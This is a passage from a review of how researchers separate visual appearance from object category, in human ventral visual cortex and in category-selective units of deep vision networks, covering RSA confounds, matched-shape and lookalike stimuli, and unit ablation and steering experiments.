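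In this example, averaging over all rotations of the stimuli solves the problem. The average similarity between directions 90 degrees apart is about 0.32 for both codes. Researchers can use this averaging only if they know the symmetry and can present enough transformed stimuli.

The result probably matters less for category hierarchies than for properties such as orientation or position, because no obvious transformation turns dogs into chairs while leaving the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. The equivalence also disappears if the task breaks the symmetry, for example if vertical lines matter more than diagonal ones. Even so, the result weakens a common defence of RSA, which is that it can mislead researchers who use it to select a model but remains a sound basis for rejecting one. Dujmović and colleagues suggested this in an earlier version of their paper. A low score can be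 good evidence that two codes are arranged differently, but it does not show that they support different abilities.

### Statistical replies from RSA's developers and users

RSA's developers have addressed several weaknesses in how RDMs are measured and compared. Cross-validated distances correct for noise, but not for a second-order confound, because the confound affects both halves of the data equally. Dujmović and colleagues produced misleading matches even between artificial networks, whose activity has no measurement noise.

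A model may have the right features in the wrong proportions, which flexible weighting can correct. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine kinds of network with fMRI responses to 62 object images. They divided each network's activity into components and adjusted the weight of each to fit human IT, using cross-validation to guard against overfitting. After training and fitting, all nine predicted human IT well.

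Reweighting would also work in the two-feature example. Tripling the hard feature's responses would make the features equally strong. Removing the easy feature would make the network match the hard-feature network perfectly, but different weights would make it match the easy-feature network just as well. A good score after reweighting is evidence that a model contains features that can reproduce the brain's distances, but only weak evidence that the model uses them in the same proportions as the brain. Reweighting also makes different models harder to tell apart.

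Researchers also need to know whether a result holds for other people and pictures. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) presents a method that resamples both at once. If one model outperforms another only because of a few unusual pictures, its advantage will vary greatly between samples. The method also cross-validates across both people and pictures, so that fitting a model to either does not inflate its score. Tests on simulated data with a known correct answer and on resampled brain recordings supported the method. But it can't detect a confound present throughout the set of pictures, such as fur on every animal.

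Research on decoding from EEG shows why classifiers should be tested on new pictures. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examines 19 papers that used recordings of ten people looking at 72 pictures from six categories. Each person saw each picture 72 times. In 18 of the papers, researchers trained and tested classifiers on different recordings of the same pictures, so a classifier could succeed by learning to recognise individual pictures rather than categories. The reanalysis suggests that this inflated accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%. Classifiers trained and tested this way could even decode invented categories whose members had nothing meaningful in common. Keeping all recordings of a picture in either the training set or the test set solves this problem, but a classifier could still be detecting a property that all members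 of a category share rather than the category itself.

Dujmović and colleagues recommend combining RSA with other measures, which can reveal errors specific to one method. However, agreement between measures is only weak support if they share a flaw. In the experiments with easy and hard features, switching from Euclidean to cosine distance gave similar results. Ramirez (2026), in *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles*, also criticises the use of convergent evidence as a principle in vision science.

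*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that similar decoding can arise from small, unrepresentative groups of neurons or units. It also reports that standard measures can't distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks that merely produce indistinguishable overall outputs. It proposes also comparing encoding manifolds, which arrange neurons by how they respond to stimuli rather than stimuli by the responses they evoke. This could reveal a difference in organisation that RSA misses, but such a difference would not by itself show that the networks behave differently.

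### Stimuli that separate rival explanations

The most direct way to address a second-order confound is to choose images for which the competing explanations predict different distances. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced controversial stimuli, which are images on which different models make conflicting predictions. Dujmović and colleagues recommend using them with RSA.

Suppose one model groups objects by whether they are animals and another by whether they are round. The two models predict the same groups for pictures of curled-up cats, hedgehogs, bookcases and ladders. Their predictions diverge if the hedgehogs are replaced with snakes stretched out straight and the ladders with footballs. If the brain's responses to the snakes are then more similar to its responses to the cats than to the bookcases, and its responses to the footballs are more similar to its responses to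 the bookcases than to the cats, the model based on roundness is wrong.

This solves a problem that more people, better scanners and more flexible weights can't, because it changes the correlation between the features rather than measuring it more precisely. But the test can only distinguish between the explanations the researchers compare. A third property, such as having eyes, could still explain why the snakes and cats produced similar responses. Vision researchers have used the same strategy to separate what an object is from what it looks like.

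## Animals, shapes and cow-shaped mugs: separating category from appearance

Dogs, cats and cows all have eyes, limbs and rounded outlines, and most tools and furniture do not. A response to these features can therefore be mistaken for a response to the category *animal*. Dujmović and his colleagues added pixels to create a confound, but almost any set of photographs already has one because shape, texture and curvature vary with category. This includes the 92 pictures for which responses formed animate and inanimate clusters.

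### Category-like patterns from unrecognisable pictures

Rice, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *Low-Level Image Properties of Visual Objects Predict Patterns of Neural Response*, tested how well simple properties of pictures predict brain activity. They used fMRI to scan 20 people looking at pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes. They summarised each picture with a GIST descriptor, a set of 512 numbers that measure the detail at eight orientations and four levels of fineness in each of 16 parts of the image.

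Categories with similar descriptors evoked similar patterns of activity across the ventral stream (r = 0.79). Some of this correlation would appear whether the ventral stream represents appearance or category, because two pictures of shoes usually look alike and belong to the same category. Without the same-category comparisons, the correlation was 0.53, which is better evidence that appearance matters, although five categories provide only ten pairs of different categories. In a second experiment, with pictures of six famous men, the descriptors did not predict which pairs of different men evoked similar patterns (r = −0.03).

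Coggan, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Category-selective patterns of neural response in the ventral visual pathway*, went further by making the same kinds of picture unrecognisable. They broke each picture down into overlapping waves of light and dark and shifted each wave by a random amount, which destroyed the object but preserved the strength of each wave. They did this either to the whole picture (global scrambling) or separately to each square of an 8 × 8 grid (local scrambling), which kept more of the layout. People named 98.4% of the intact pictures correctly, 6.9% of the locally scrambled ones and 0.8% of the globally scrambled ones.

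Another 22 people saw the pictures in a scanner, with the scrambled ones first. Locally scrambled pictures from each of the five categories evoked a distinct pattern of brain activity, and the table of similarities between these patterns correlated at 0.88 with the table for intact pictures. For globally scrambled pictures, the correlation was 0.53, and only bottles evoked a reliably distinct pattern. These correlations probably overstate the match because they include similarities within each category, which are high in both tables whenever the patterns are reliable.

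The scrambled pictures also left some of the response unexplained. In individual participants, the match for local scrambling averaged 0.70, below the noise ceiling of 0.92. But scrambling destroys an object's outline as well as its meaning, so the shortfall is not necessarily an effect of category. *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties* reports that patterns for scrambled objects emerged in much the same way as those for intact objects but did not last as long.

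Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, used texforms, images that keep an object's texture and coarse form but leave it unrecognisable. Texforms were enough to produce the large-scale organisation of object-selective cortex along the entire ventral stream. Measures of curvature and the intermediate layers of an image-recognition network both predicted the patterns of activity well. Long and her colleagues attribute a substantial portion of the organisation, but not all of it, to mid-level features.

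Visual features seem to be most informative about coarse categories. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, people looking at simple textures made from photographs could identify coarse categories better than fine ones. Researchers could also decode coarse categories from the brain activity the textures evoked. *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* simulated cortical responses with an artificial network and found that features from its middle layers were enough to separate biological objects, non-biological objects and background scenes. The top split of a supposed hierarchy may therefore be the easiest to produce from visual features alone.

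### Snakes and ropes

Experiments with scrambled pictures can show that appearance is enough to produce category-like patterns, but they can't show whether category adds anything when people recognise the object. Testing this requires pictures in which shape and category vary independently. Suppose any two pictures evoke patterns at least 0.2 apart, a difference in shape adds 0.6 to that distance, and a difference in category adds 0.1.

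| Pair | Shape | Category | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake and worm | Same | Same | 0.2 |
| Snake and rope | Same | Different | 0.3 |
| Snake and ladybird | Different | Same | 0.8 |
| Snake and computer mouse | Different | Different | 0.9 |

If an experiment includes only long animals and round objects, every pair from different categories also differs in shape. The effect of category then appears to be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, seven times its true size. If the experiment includes all four kinds of pair, researchers can hold the difference in shape constant and recover the correct value, 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

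Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016), in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, used 16 kinds of object in four groups. Each group had two animals and two inanimate objects, all of roughly the same shape. To check the matching, the researchers asked people outside the scanner to find one odd picture among 15 copies of another. The longer the search took, the more alike the two pictures looked. Within the groups, animals looked no more like each other than like the inanimate objects.

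The researchers then scanned 18 people and analysed data from 17. They used a separate set of ordinary pictures to locate regions that responded more strongly either to animals or to inanimate objects, and these regions showed the same difference when people viewed the matched pictures. The difference was significant for six of the eight pairs, including the snake and the rope. It narrowly missed significance for the ladybird and the computer mouse (p = 0.052), and there was no sign of it for the snail and the bun.

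To measure what category added to visual similarity, the researchers fitted this equation to the patterns of activity in small patches throughout the brain:

neural dissimilarity = β₁ × visual dissimilarity + β₂ × category difference

Visual dissimilarity comes from the search times, and category difference is 0 for two animals or two objects and 1 for a mixed pair. β₂ measures the effect of category after accounting for visual dissimilarity. It was reliably above zero in clusters with a total volume of 7.9 cm³, centred on the fusiform gyrus in both hemispheres and the side of the left occipital lobe. β₁ was reliably above zero across 51.9 cm³, including the primary visual cortex.

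Proklova and colleagues repeated the analysis with separate search times for outlines and patches of texture. The category clusters shrank only slightly, to 6.9 cm³. In the original analysis, category had an independent effect in 33% of the voxels in the ventral animal-preferring regions, and visual dissimilarity had an independent effect in 64%. These figures measure how widespread the effects were, not how strong. They are still good evidence that the measured differences in shape and texture do not fully explain the animate–inanimate division.

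In 2016 Stefania Bracci and Hans Op de Beeck also reported an experiment that varied shape and category independently. The results of both experiments fit a gradual change along occipitotemporal cortex, with visual properties dominating towards the back and category mattering more towards the front. In *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, He, Hung and Cheung (2020) addressed the GIST result more directly by comparing round and elongated animals with round and elongated tools that had similar GIST statistics. They still found robust category-selective responses.

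The main weakness of these designs is that they never match the appearance of animals and objects completely. A snake, for example, has a head and eyes that a rope lacks. Eyes might do little to speed up a visual search but strongly affect a region that responds to faces. Proklova and her colleagues accept that some visual differences between their animals and objects may have remained.

Visual features can't be the whole explanation, though. *Factors determining where category-selective areas emerge in visual cortex*, by Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie, describes an experiment in which people blind from birth heard sounds associated with faces, bodies, objects and scenes, such as laughter for faces. The sounds activated occipitotemporal cortex in a spatial pattern similar to the one pictures produce in sighted people. But Proklova and her colleagues note that this part of the brain can also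 extract shape from other senses, so the finding does not rule out shape as a factor.

### The dispute over object space

In 2020 Bao, She, McGill and Tsao made the more radical proposal that category-selective regions in macaque IT cortex are parts of a general map of objects. As *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* explains, they took the activity of one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found the two directions along which it varied most. One ran roughly from stubby to spiky objects and the other from animate to inanimate ones. Dividing each direction in half gives four kinds of object, and they matched each kind to a network of regions in IT.

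On this account, face patches lie where neurons prefer stubby, animate objects, and body patches lie where they prefer spiky, animate ones. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* similarly describes category-selective regions as sectors of a general object space. The object space still has an animate–inanimate axis, but the axis comes from a network's responses to photographs. "Animate" is a label for the objects at one end, and those objects may also share visual features such as fur or curved outlines.

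Faces are usually stubby and bodies spiky, so a map based on shape predicts much the same responses as a division between faces and bodies. Yargholi and Op de Beeck (2023) separated the two explanations in people by using pictures in which faces were as likely as bodies to be spiky. Animacy and the distinction between faces and bodies helped explain activity in occipitotemporal cortex, but the stubby–spiky dimension did not.

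This counts against the map as a general account of the human brain, but shape may still matter in particular places. *The coding of spiky objects in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices* reports several areas that responded more strongly to spiky objects than to stubby ones, such as to a crane than to a penguin, and none that showed the opposite pattern. The front part of one supposedly body-selective area was selective for spikiness rather than bodies. Even in monkeys, two dimensions seem to be too few. The study that explains how Bao and colleagues built the map found the same four networks in two animals, but those networks could not account for gaps between the strips of cortex that responded more strongly to animate things. The study used a map with 25 dimensions instead.

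### The cow-shaped mug

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, used objects that look like animals to separate category from appearance. They collected nine sets of three pictures, each with an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike, which was the same kind of object shaped like the animal. One set contained a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The lookalikes should group with the ordinary objects if responses depend on animacy, and with the animals if they depend on appearance.

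| Pair | Prediction from animacy | Prediction from appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Cow and cow-shaped mug | Different | Similar |
| Mug and cow-shaped mug | Similar | Different |
| Cow and mug | Different | Different |

Across all pairs of the 27 pictures, the two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.07, so the experiment could distinguish them. The researchers compared each set with people's similarity judgments and with the final layers of two image classifiers.

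| RDM | Correlation with animacy | Correlation with appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

Scans from the 16 people included in the analysis showed the opposite result in the ventral cortex. Activity patterns there matched the prediction based on appearance significantly better than the one based on animacy, and neither prediction matched activity in V1. Appearance dominated regardless of the task, even when participants had to report whether each picture showed a living animal, which required them to group the cow-shaped mug with the ordinary one.

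Animacy also correlated significantly with activity in the front part of ventral cortex. This could have come entirely from pairs such as the cow and the ordinary mug, for which both predictions are the same. Bracci and colleagues therefore compared animals with lookalikes directly. They averaged the correlations between patterns within each group and subtracted the correlation between the groups, leaving out matched pairs such as the cow and the cow-shaped mug. The difference was reliable in the front part of ventral cortex, so the region did distinguish animals from lookalikes, though less strongly than it distinguished lookalikes from ordinary objects. In the back part, the difference between animals and lookalikes was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

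The front part also carried more information about the animal than about the object. Its response to a lookalike resembled its response to the corresponding animal more than its responses to other animals. It showed no significant advantage for the corresponding object over other objects, so its activity did not reliably identify a cow-shaped mug as a mug. Image classifiers and people's judgments carried information about both the animal and the object.

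The contrast with human behaviour may come partly from the slow task of arranging pictures on a screen, which Mur and her colleagues also used. Bracci and her colleagues suggest that a faster task might have matched the brain data better. The contrast with the networks depends little on the choice of layer, since animacy had the advantage over appearance throughout both networks. The correlation with appearance rose to about 0.2 near the end of each network, then fell in the final layer. That layer scores each of 1,000 categories, so training directly favoured separating mugs from cows.

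The experiment also does not show whether ventral cortex responded only to visual features, such as eyes and legs, or represented the animal that an object depicts. A cow-shaped mug is not alive, but it depicts a cow, as a photograph does. The experiment is still strong evidence against a representation of which things are actually alive.

In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) used EEG to measure when the brain groups lookalikes with animals. The first responses to lookalikes were very similar to those for animals and very different from those for ordinary objects. Activity that reflected what the lookalikes really were appeared later and was weaker. This suggests that the bias arises as signals first pass through the visual system, not from later feedback.

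In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tried to produce the same bias in artificial networks. The bias appeared when they trained networks explicitly on objects that look like animals. Other approaches did not produce it, including training on the animate–inanimate distinction, weighting shape over texture, and adding recurrent connections. A network can therefore learn to separate animals from ordinary objects and still treat a cow-shaped mug differently from how the human brain does.

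### Degrees of animacy

Lookalikes such as cow-shaped mugs fall between typical animate and inanimate things, and so do some animals. In the earlier fMRI experiment on the animacy continuum, brain activity for the less animate species was closer to activity for artificial objects. Bracci and her colleagues suggest that the brain may respond less similarly to insects and humans because insects' eyes and mouths are less prominent, not because people think of insects as less alive.

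*Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* supports a similar explanation. It compared the effects of taxonomy with those of the division between faces and bodies, and found that the apparent continuum reflected how closely animals resembled human faces and bodies. Taxonomy did not seem to have a separate effect. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) reached a different conclusion in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*. They chose animals whose visual categorisability (how clearly an animal has features typical of animals) was unrelated to their agency (how far people see the animal as a social agent). The two factors each explained a separate part of the continuum, and together they explained all of it.

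Visual resemblance contributes to the gradient in both accounts, but they differ on whether it is enough to explain the gradient. This is difficult to resolve partly because "animate" has several meanings. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* lists being alive, looking like an animal, being able to move, having agency and being unpredictable. A cow-shaped mug only looks like an animal, whereas a living cow has most or all of these properties.

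Suppose that a region responds only to how human-like a thing's face and body are. A monkey scores 0.9, a dog 0.7, a bird 0.5, a beetle 0.2, a hammer 0.1 and a chair 0. A classifier with a threshold of 0.15 separates the animals from the objects perfectly. But hierarchical clustering puts the monkey, dog and bird on one branch and the beetle, hammer and chair on the other, so the main division in the region's responses does not match the category *animal*. A beetle is as much an animal as a dog is, but the graded response does not represent them as equal members of that category.

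A classifier can also succeed when animals form several separate groups, and Baldassi and colleagues explain their decoding result this way. In their monkey data, faces and four-limbed animals formed compact groups, but animate things as a whole did not.

Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016), in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, tested nested categories more directly. They described 96 pictures with a hierarchy of labels such as "human", "mammal" and "animal", and separately with visual features and parts such as "eye" and "tail". Neither description predicted distances in human IT significantly better than the other, and combining them did not help. The labels better predicted people's similarity judgments. The IT data are therefore compatible with a category hierarchy but provide no evidence for one beyond what visual features can explain.

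### Features that carry category information

A region could also represent categories through visual features, which Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2017), in *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*, call feature-based categorical coding. For example, a region might combine evidence from eyes, limbs and fur into a response that tracks the category *animal* better than any single feature does. Proklova's results with matched pairs fit this account, because an effect of category remained after the researchers accounted for outline and texture. Such a code can fail on a cow-shaped mug, which has visual features of an animal but isn't one.

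Op de Beeck and colleagues defend a related view. Maps of shape and other visual properties appear in occipitotemporal cortex even when the stimuli do not differ in category, and category selectivity remains when researchers control for those properties. Selectivity for category is also correlated with selectivity for visual properties. For instance, face-selective areas respond more strongly to round, convex shapes, while a scene-selective area responds more strongly to straight lines. On this view, a region's response to curvature does not rule out category selectivity.

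*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* makes a stronger claim for categories. The researchers fitted artificial networks to brain responses without specifying what each region should prefer. Units selective for faces and other categories emerged anyway, and the researchers interpreted this as evidence that the regions respond to the categories themselves. But if the pictures used for fitting do not separate category from appearance, a network could reproduce the responses by learning either. Matched pictures would test the claim better.

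### Matched controls for a model

Researchers can use the same designs to test whether an image classifier represents *animal* or only the typical appearance of animals. For each shape, they need several animals and several objects, so that neither shape nor texture predicts the category. Snakes and ropes help test only the top split of a hierarchy, between animals and objects. Lower levels need their own controls. To test whether a network represents *dog*, for example, researchers could include wolves, which resemble many dogs, and hairless dogs, which lack the typical fur.

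The measure of visual similarity should not come from the layer under test. If that layer already represents animals, removing everything its distances predict will also remove the category. GIST descriptors and human search times are safer because they can be obtained without the network. Researchers can then fit Proklova's equation at every layer and check whether category has an effect beyond visual similarity. As with the brain data, any remaining effect could come from a feature that the measure misses.

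Probes should also be tested on shapes that were not in their training data. A researcher could train an animal probe on three of Proklova's four groups of shapes and test it on the fourth. A probe that relied on legs would then fail on snakes. Another control is to compare texforms with photographs. If a network's animate–inanimate split is just as strong for texforms, the split does not require recognisable objects.

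A test that uses lookalikes needs a prediction in advance, because the correct grouping depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a network represents which things are alive, a toy dog should group with other toys, but grouping it with dogs would not count against the weaker claim that the network represents what a picture depicts. For language models, the equivalent problem is to separate the meaning of words from the statistics of how people use them.

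## Category-selective units in artificial vision networks

Researchers can run an fMRI localiser on an artificial network by giving it the same pictures and finding the units that respond more strongly to one category than to others. They can then switch off all of these selective units at once, which is impossible in a person, and measure what the network can no longer recognise. This provides much more direct evidence than decoding that the network uses these units for recognition. It is less clear whether the units resemble those in the brain, and most of the experiments do not test for a hierarchy.

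### Running a localiser on a network

Several groups have used the fLoc image set to find category-selective units. It contains 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. Researchers also used it to locate selective brain regions in the people scanned for the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. In a network, they record every unit's response to every picture. To count as face-selective, a unit must respond significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories separately.

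The threshold varies widely. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, used 40 pictures per category and required p < 0.05 in each comparison. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used all 288 and required a t-value above 7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 7 in a trillion. The second threshold sounds far stricter, but t grows with the number of pictures:

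t = d × √(n/2)

Here n is the number of pictures in each category, and d is the difference between the two average responses, measured in standard deviations. With 288 pictures, a unit passes if d is above 0.58. With 40 pictures and p < 0.05, it passes if d is above about 0.45. Neither threshold requires a strong preference. If responses are normally distributed, a unit with d = 0.58 responds more to a random face than to a random object only 66% of the time.

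It is essential to test category-selective units on a second set of pictures. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found that 14.6% of the units in one layer of an untrained network passed their localiser, compared with 35.7% after training. They then tested the units on colour pictures that included many kinds of object, whereas the objects in the first set were all cars or guitars. Only the trained network's units kept their preferences. Dipani and Ratan Murty had similar results with 20 untrained networks.

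This check guards against circular analysis, and also against the possibility that the untrained units responded to an incidental property of the face pictures, such as their typical brightness or layout. New pictures in the same style would have shared that property, so the units would have passed again.

### Selectivity without category labels

Prince and colleagues trained their main network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs without labels, using a form of contrastive self-supervised learning. Their method makes two distorted copies of each photograph and adjusts the network so that both copies produce similar outputs and different photographs produce different ones. Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words emerged within the same layers, and they were more numerous and more selective in deeper layers.

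A network therefore doesn't need a face-recognition task, or any category labels, to develop face-selective units. But categories influenced the training, because ImageNet's creators collected its photographs by WordNet category. The result doesn't show that the same units would emerge from an unselected stream of images.

Training with language also seems to affect category selectivity. Lu and Wang compared an image classifier with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, using the same basic architecture for both. In the last convolutional layer, 5.98% of CLIP's units were scene-selective, compared with 0.81% of the classifier's. CLIP also had more units selective for faces, bodies and words, but its selective units generally had weaker preferences. Lu and Wang attribute the difference to language, but the two models also learned from different photographs, which could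 have had the same effect.

### Switching off selective units

To test whether the selective units matter for recognition, Prince and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories using their network's activity. The correct category was among the classifier's five highest-ranked categories for 61.5% of pictures. They then set the output of every face-selective unit to zero and repeated the test without retraining anything.

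For the ten categories with the largest losses, top-five accuracy fell by 53.2 percentage points. Switching off the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same categories by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the ten categories using half of the test pictures and measured the drop in accuracy on the other half, so noise in individual pictures can't explain the result.

The results for all 1,000 categories are more informative than those for the ten worst-affected, which were bound to show a large effect because they were selected for it. The damage from switching off one kind of unit was almost unrelated to the damage from switching off another, with an average correlation of 0.02. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units produced no meaningful differences between categories. These results are strong evidence that the network and its classifier use different selective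 units to recognise different things.

They are weaker evidence that the units are best described as face units. ImageNet has no category for faces, and the worst-affected categories included several breeds of dog and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The localiser had no category for animals, so it could not have identified a unit as selective for dogs. Errors on several breeds at once do not by themselves show that the network lost a general *dog* representation, of the kind a hierarchy would include. The breeds may simply have in common two eyes above a muzzle, and removing a detector for that arrangement would cause the same errors.

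Setting units to zero can also miss some of their effects. Accuracy fell most for the categories that strongly activated the units set to zero (the correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57). Some of this correlation follows from the method itself, since setting a unit to zero changes nothing for a picture that already leaves it at zero. A face unit's zero response might help a network classify a picture as a chair, much as weak responses are part of the code in Haxby's account, but this test would miss that contribution. Setting each unit to its average response instead would reveal such effects.

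### How specialised and distributed coding fit together

Prince and colleagues propose contrastive coding, which combines parts of both older views. All the units in a layer learn together to tell photographs apart, so each unit's preference depends on what the others respond to. As a result, information about a category is available across much of the layer, as in distributed coding, but recognising the category may depend on only a few of those units, as in a specialised system.

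Their classifier shows that such a system can work. They penalised it for using many connections, and 85.4% of its weights were close to zero after training, yet its top-five accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of an ordinary classifier. The ablation results did not depend on the penalty, since they also held with the ordinary classifier.

The account is consistent with Haxby's decoding results, but it doesn't show that the brain works this way, because a classifier attached to a network can't reveal which neurons later brain areas use.

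### Do the units match the brain's?

Two studies from 2026 compared selective units with the FFA and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), a scene-selective region, and reached different conclusions.

Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 35 trained networks against fMRI data from eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. They averaged the responses of all the selective voxels in a region, or all the selective units in a layer, to get one value per photograph. After correction for noise, the FFA's responses in different people correlated at 0.98, and results for the PPA and a body-selective region were similar. Even the best network fell short of the agreement between people by 0.32 for face-selective units, 0.25 for body-selective units and 0.31 for scene-selective units. The gaps were larger when they compared RDMs, at 0.43, 0.62 and 0.75 respectively.

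Some of the differences between the network units and the brain regions were easy to interpret. Face-selective units distinguished human faces from animal faces more strongly than face-selective brain regions did. The PPA responded much less to scenes that contained people, while scene-selective units were less affected. The researchers developed their hypotheses about these differences using one person and one network, then tested them on other people, pictures and networks.

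Janini and Cichy (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*. They compared eight self-supervised networks with fMRI data from 32 people, using 40 kinds of picture chosen to test well-known properties of the FFA and PPA. The average responses of face-selective units correlated at 0.73 with the FFA's, and those of scene-selective units at 0.93 with the PPA's. The correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83 when pictures from the preferred category were excluded. The table lists some of the individual tests.

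| Comparison | Brain region's preference | Result in the eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Curved or straight-edged objects | FFA: curved; PPA: straight-edged | Same preferences in all eight |
| Animals or objects | FFA: animals | Same preference overall |
| Cartoon faces or objects | FFA: cartoon faces | Same in one, opposite in four |
| Eyes or objects | FFA: eyes | Same in four, opposite in three |
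| Empty rooms or several pieces of furniture | PPA: empty rooms | Same in three, opposite in four |

Both the FFA and the networks still responded more strongly to animals than to objects when the pictures were texforms, which people can't recognise. The networks therefore reproduced part of the animate–inanimate division, but they could do so from texture and coarse form alone.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Janini and Cichy averaged over all the pictures in each category, whereas Dipani and Ratan Murty compared individual photographs. Suppose the FFA's responses are 9 and 7 to two faces and 3 and 1 to two objects, while a network's responses to the same four pictures are 7, 9, 1 and 3. The category averages match exactly and the correlation across the four pictures is 0.8, although the order within each category is reversed. A network can therefore reproduce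 a region's broad preferences but not its finer distinctions, and claims about the lower levels of a hierarchy depend on those distinctions.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also tried to predict responses in the brain from weighted combinations of units. Leaving out the selective units made little difference to the predictions, while using only the selective units made them much worse. This is consistent with the ablation results, because the researchers removed units only from the equation that predicted the brain's responses and left the network itself intact. The experiment shows that other units contain much of the same information, but it doesn't show that the network can recognise faces without its face-selective units.

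### Training without the preferred category

A deprivation experiment removes one category from the training pictures to test whether selectivity for it still develops. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes one in which researchers removed every photograph labelled as containing a person, then trained a network to predict the FFA's fMRI responses to the remaining photographs.

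The researchers tested the network on new photographs that contained people. For each modelled voxel, they found the part of a photograph that drove its response and compared it with the part showing a head. They scored the match by dividing the area where the two parts overlapped by their combined area. The median score fell from about 0.13 after normal training to 0.08 after training without people. However, heads were still the best match for 1,935 modelled voxels, compared with 2,192 after normal training. Much of the preference also remained when the researchers removed animals from the training photographs.

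The FFA must respond in a graded way to features that heads share with other things. If it responded only to faces, it would have responded equally to all photographs without people, and the network could not have learned a preference for heads from those responses. The researchers generated images to activate the deprived network as strongly as possible. These images contained concentric circles, which suggests that roundness is one of the shared features.

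This agrees with the smooth distribution of the FFA's responses to 720 concepts. But the median score fell by more than a third, so photographs of people did contribute to the preference. Some face-like things, such as dolls and statues, may also have remained in the training set. The experiment tests where a preference can come from, so it is not evidence that either the brain or the network uses the preference for recognition.

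### Driving and suppressing face-selective units

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) switched off units in a network to test whether it depended on them, and increased units' activity to test whether this could change its answers. They started with an existing model that processes video, sound and text, arranged its units on a simulated sheet of cortex, and trained it further so that neighbouring units responded alike. In the resulting model, Topo-Omni, a localiser found a cluster of 339 face-selective units. Across ten kinds of stimulus, the cluster's average responses correlated at 0.88 with those of the FFA.

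The researchers calculated a concept vector for faces from the units' activity. When they added this vector to 15% of the face-selective units, the model identified nearly every stimulus as a face. When they subtracted it from the most selective 10%, the model identified almost no faces but still identified most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units selective for those other categories had little effect on how well the model identified faces.

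AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the units are both necessary and sufficient for the model to perceive faces. The evidence that the model uses these units to perceive faces is strong, but the support for "necessary" depends on how far the intervention pushed their activity. Suppose a unit averages 5 for faces and 1 for everything else, so its component of the vector is 4. Subtracting the vector once from a typical face response gives 1, which is normal for other pictures. Subtracting it twice gives −3, a value the unit might never otherwise produce, and this abnormal input to later layers could cause the errors. The model still performed well on other categories, which makes a general disruption unlikely but doesn't rule out one that affects only faces.

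The driving experiment shows that later layers use this activity as evidence of a face. It doesn't show that the units normally respond only to faces, or that they carry out the whole process of recognising a face. Driving the units selective for bodies, scenes and objects had much weaker effects, so the result for faces may not extend to other categories.

### Expert modules

A mixture-of-experts network has separate modules, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only a few of them. Researchers often describe an expert by the categories that the router sends to it. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, tested whether such descriptions are accurate in self-supervised vision networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which processed each picture.

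They bypassed the router and ran every picture through every expert to find which pictures each expert responded to most strongly. With pictures from ten categories, one expert seemed to prefer deer. With the much more varied THINGS photographs, it responded most strongly to grainy, finely detailed textures, which the deer pictures also had. In a network with four experts, 66 properties that people use to compare objects explained 42–54% of the variation in the router's preferences, but only 13–20% of the variation in how strongly the experts responded.

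An expert can affect the network's output for a picture only if it receives that picture. Routing therefore shows which experts could have contributed to the output, but not what they contributed. Forcing pictures through an expert shows what it responds to, but not whether the network relies on that response. Switching off experts would have tested this directly, but Tangtartharakul and Storrs did not do so.

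When they compared ten networks, each with four experts and trained from a different random starting point, they found two main groups of experts. One group responded most strongly to animate, organic and irregularly textured things, and the other to artificial things with regular shapes. The division is therefore reproducible, but texture and shape varied along with animacy, so it might not be a division between categories.

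### Animals and their usual backgrounds

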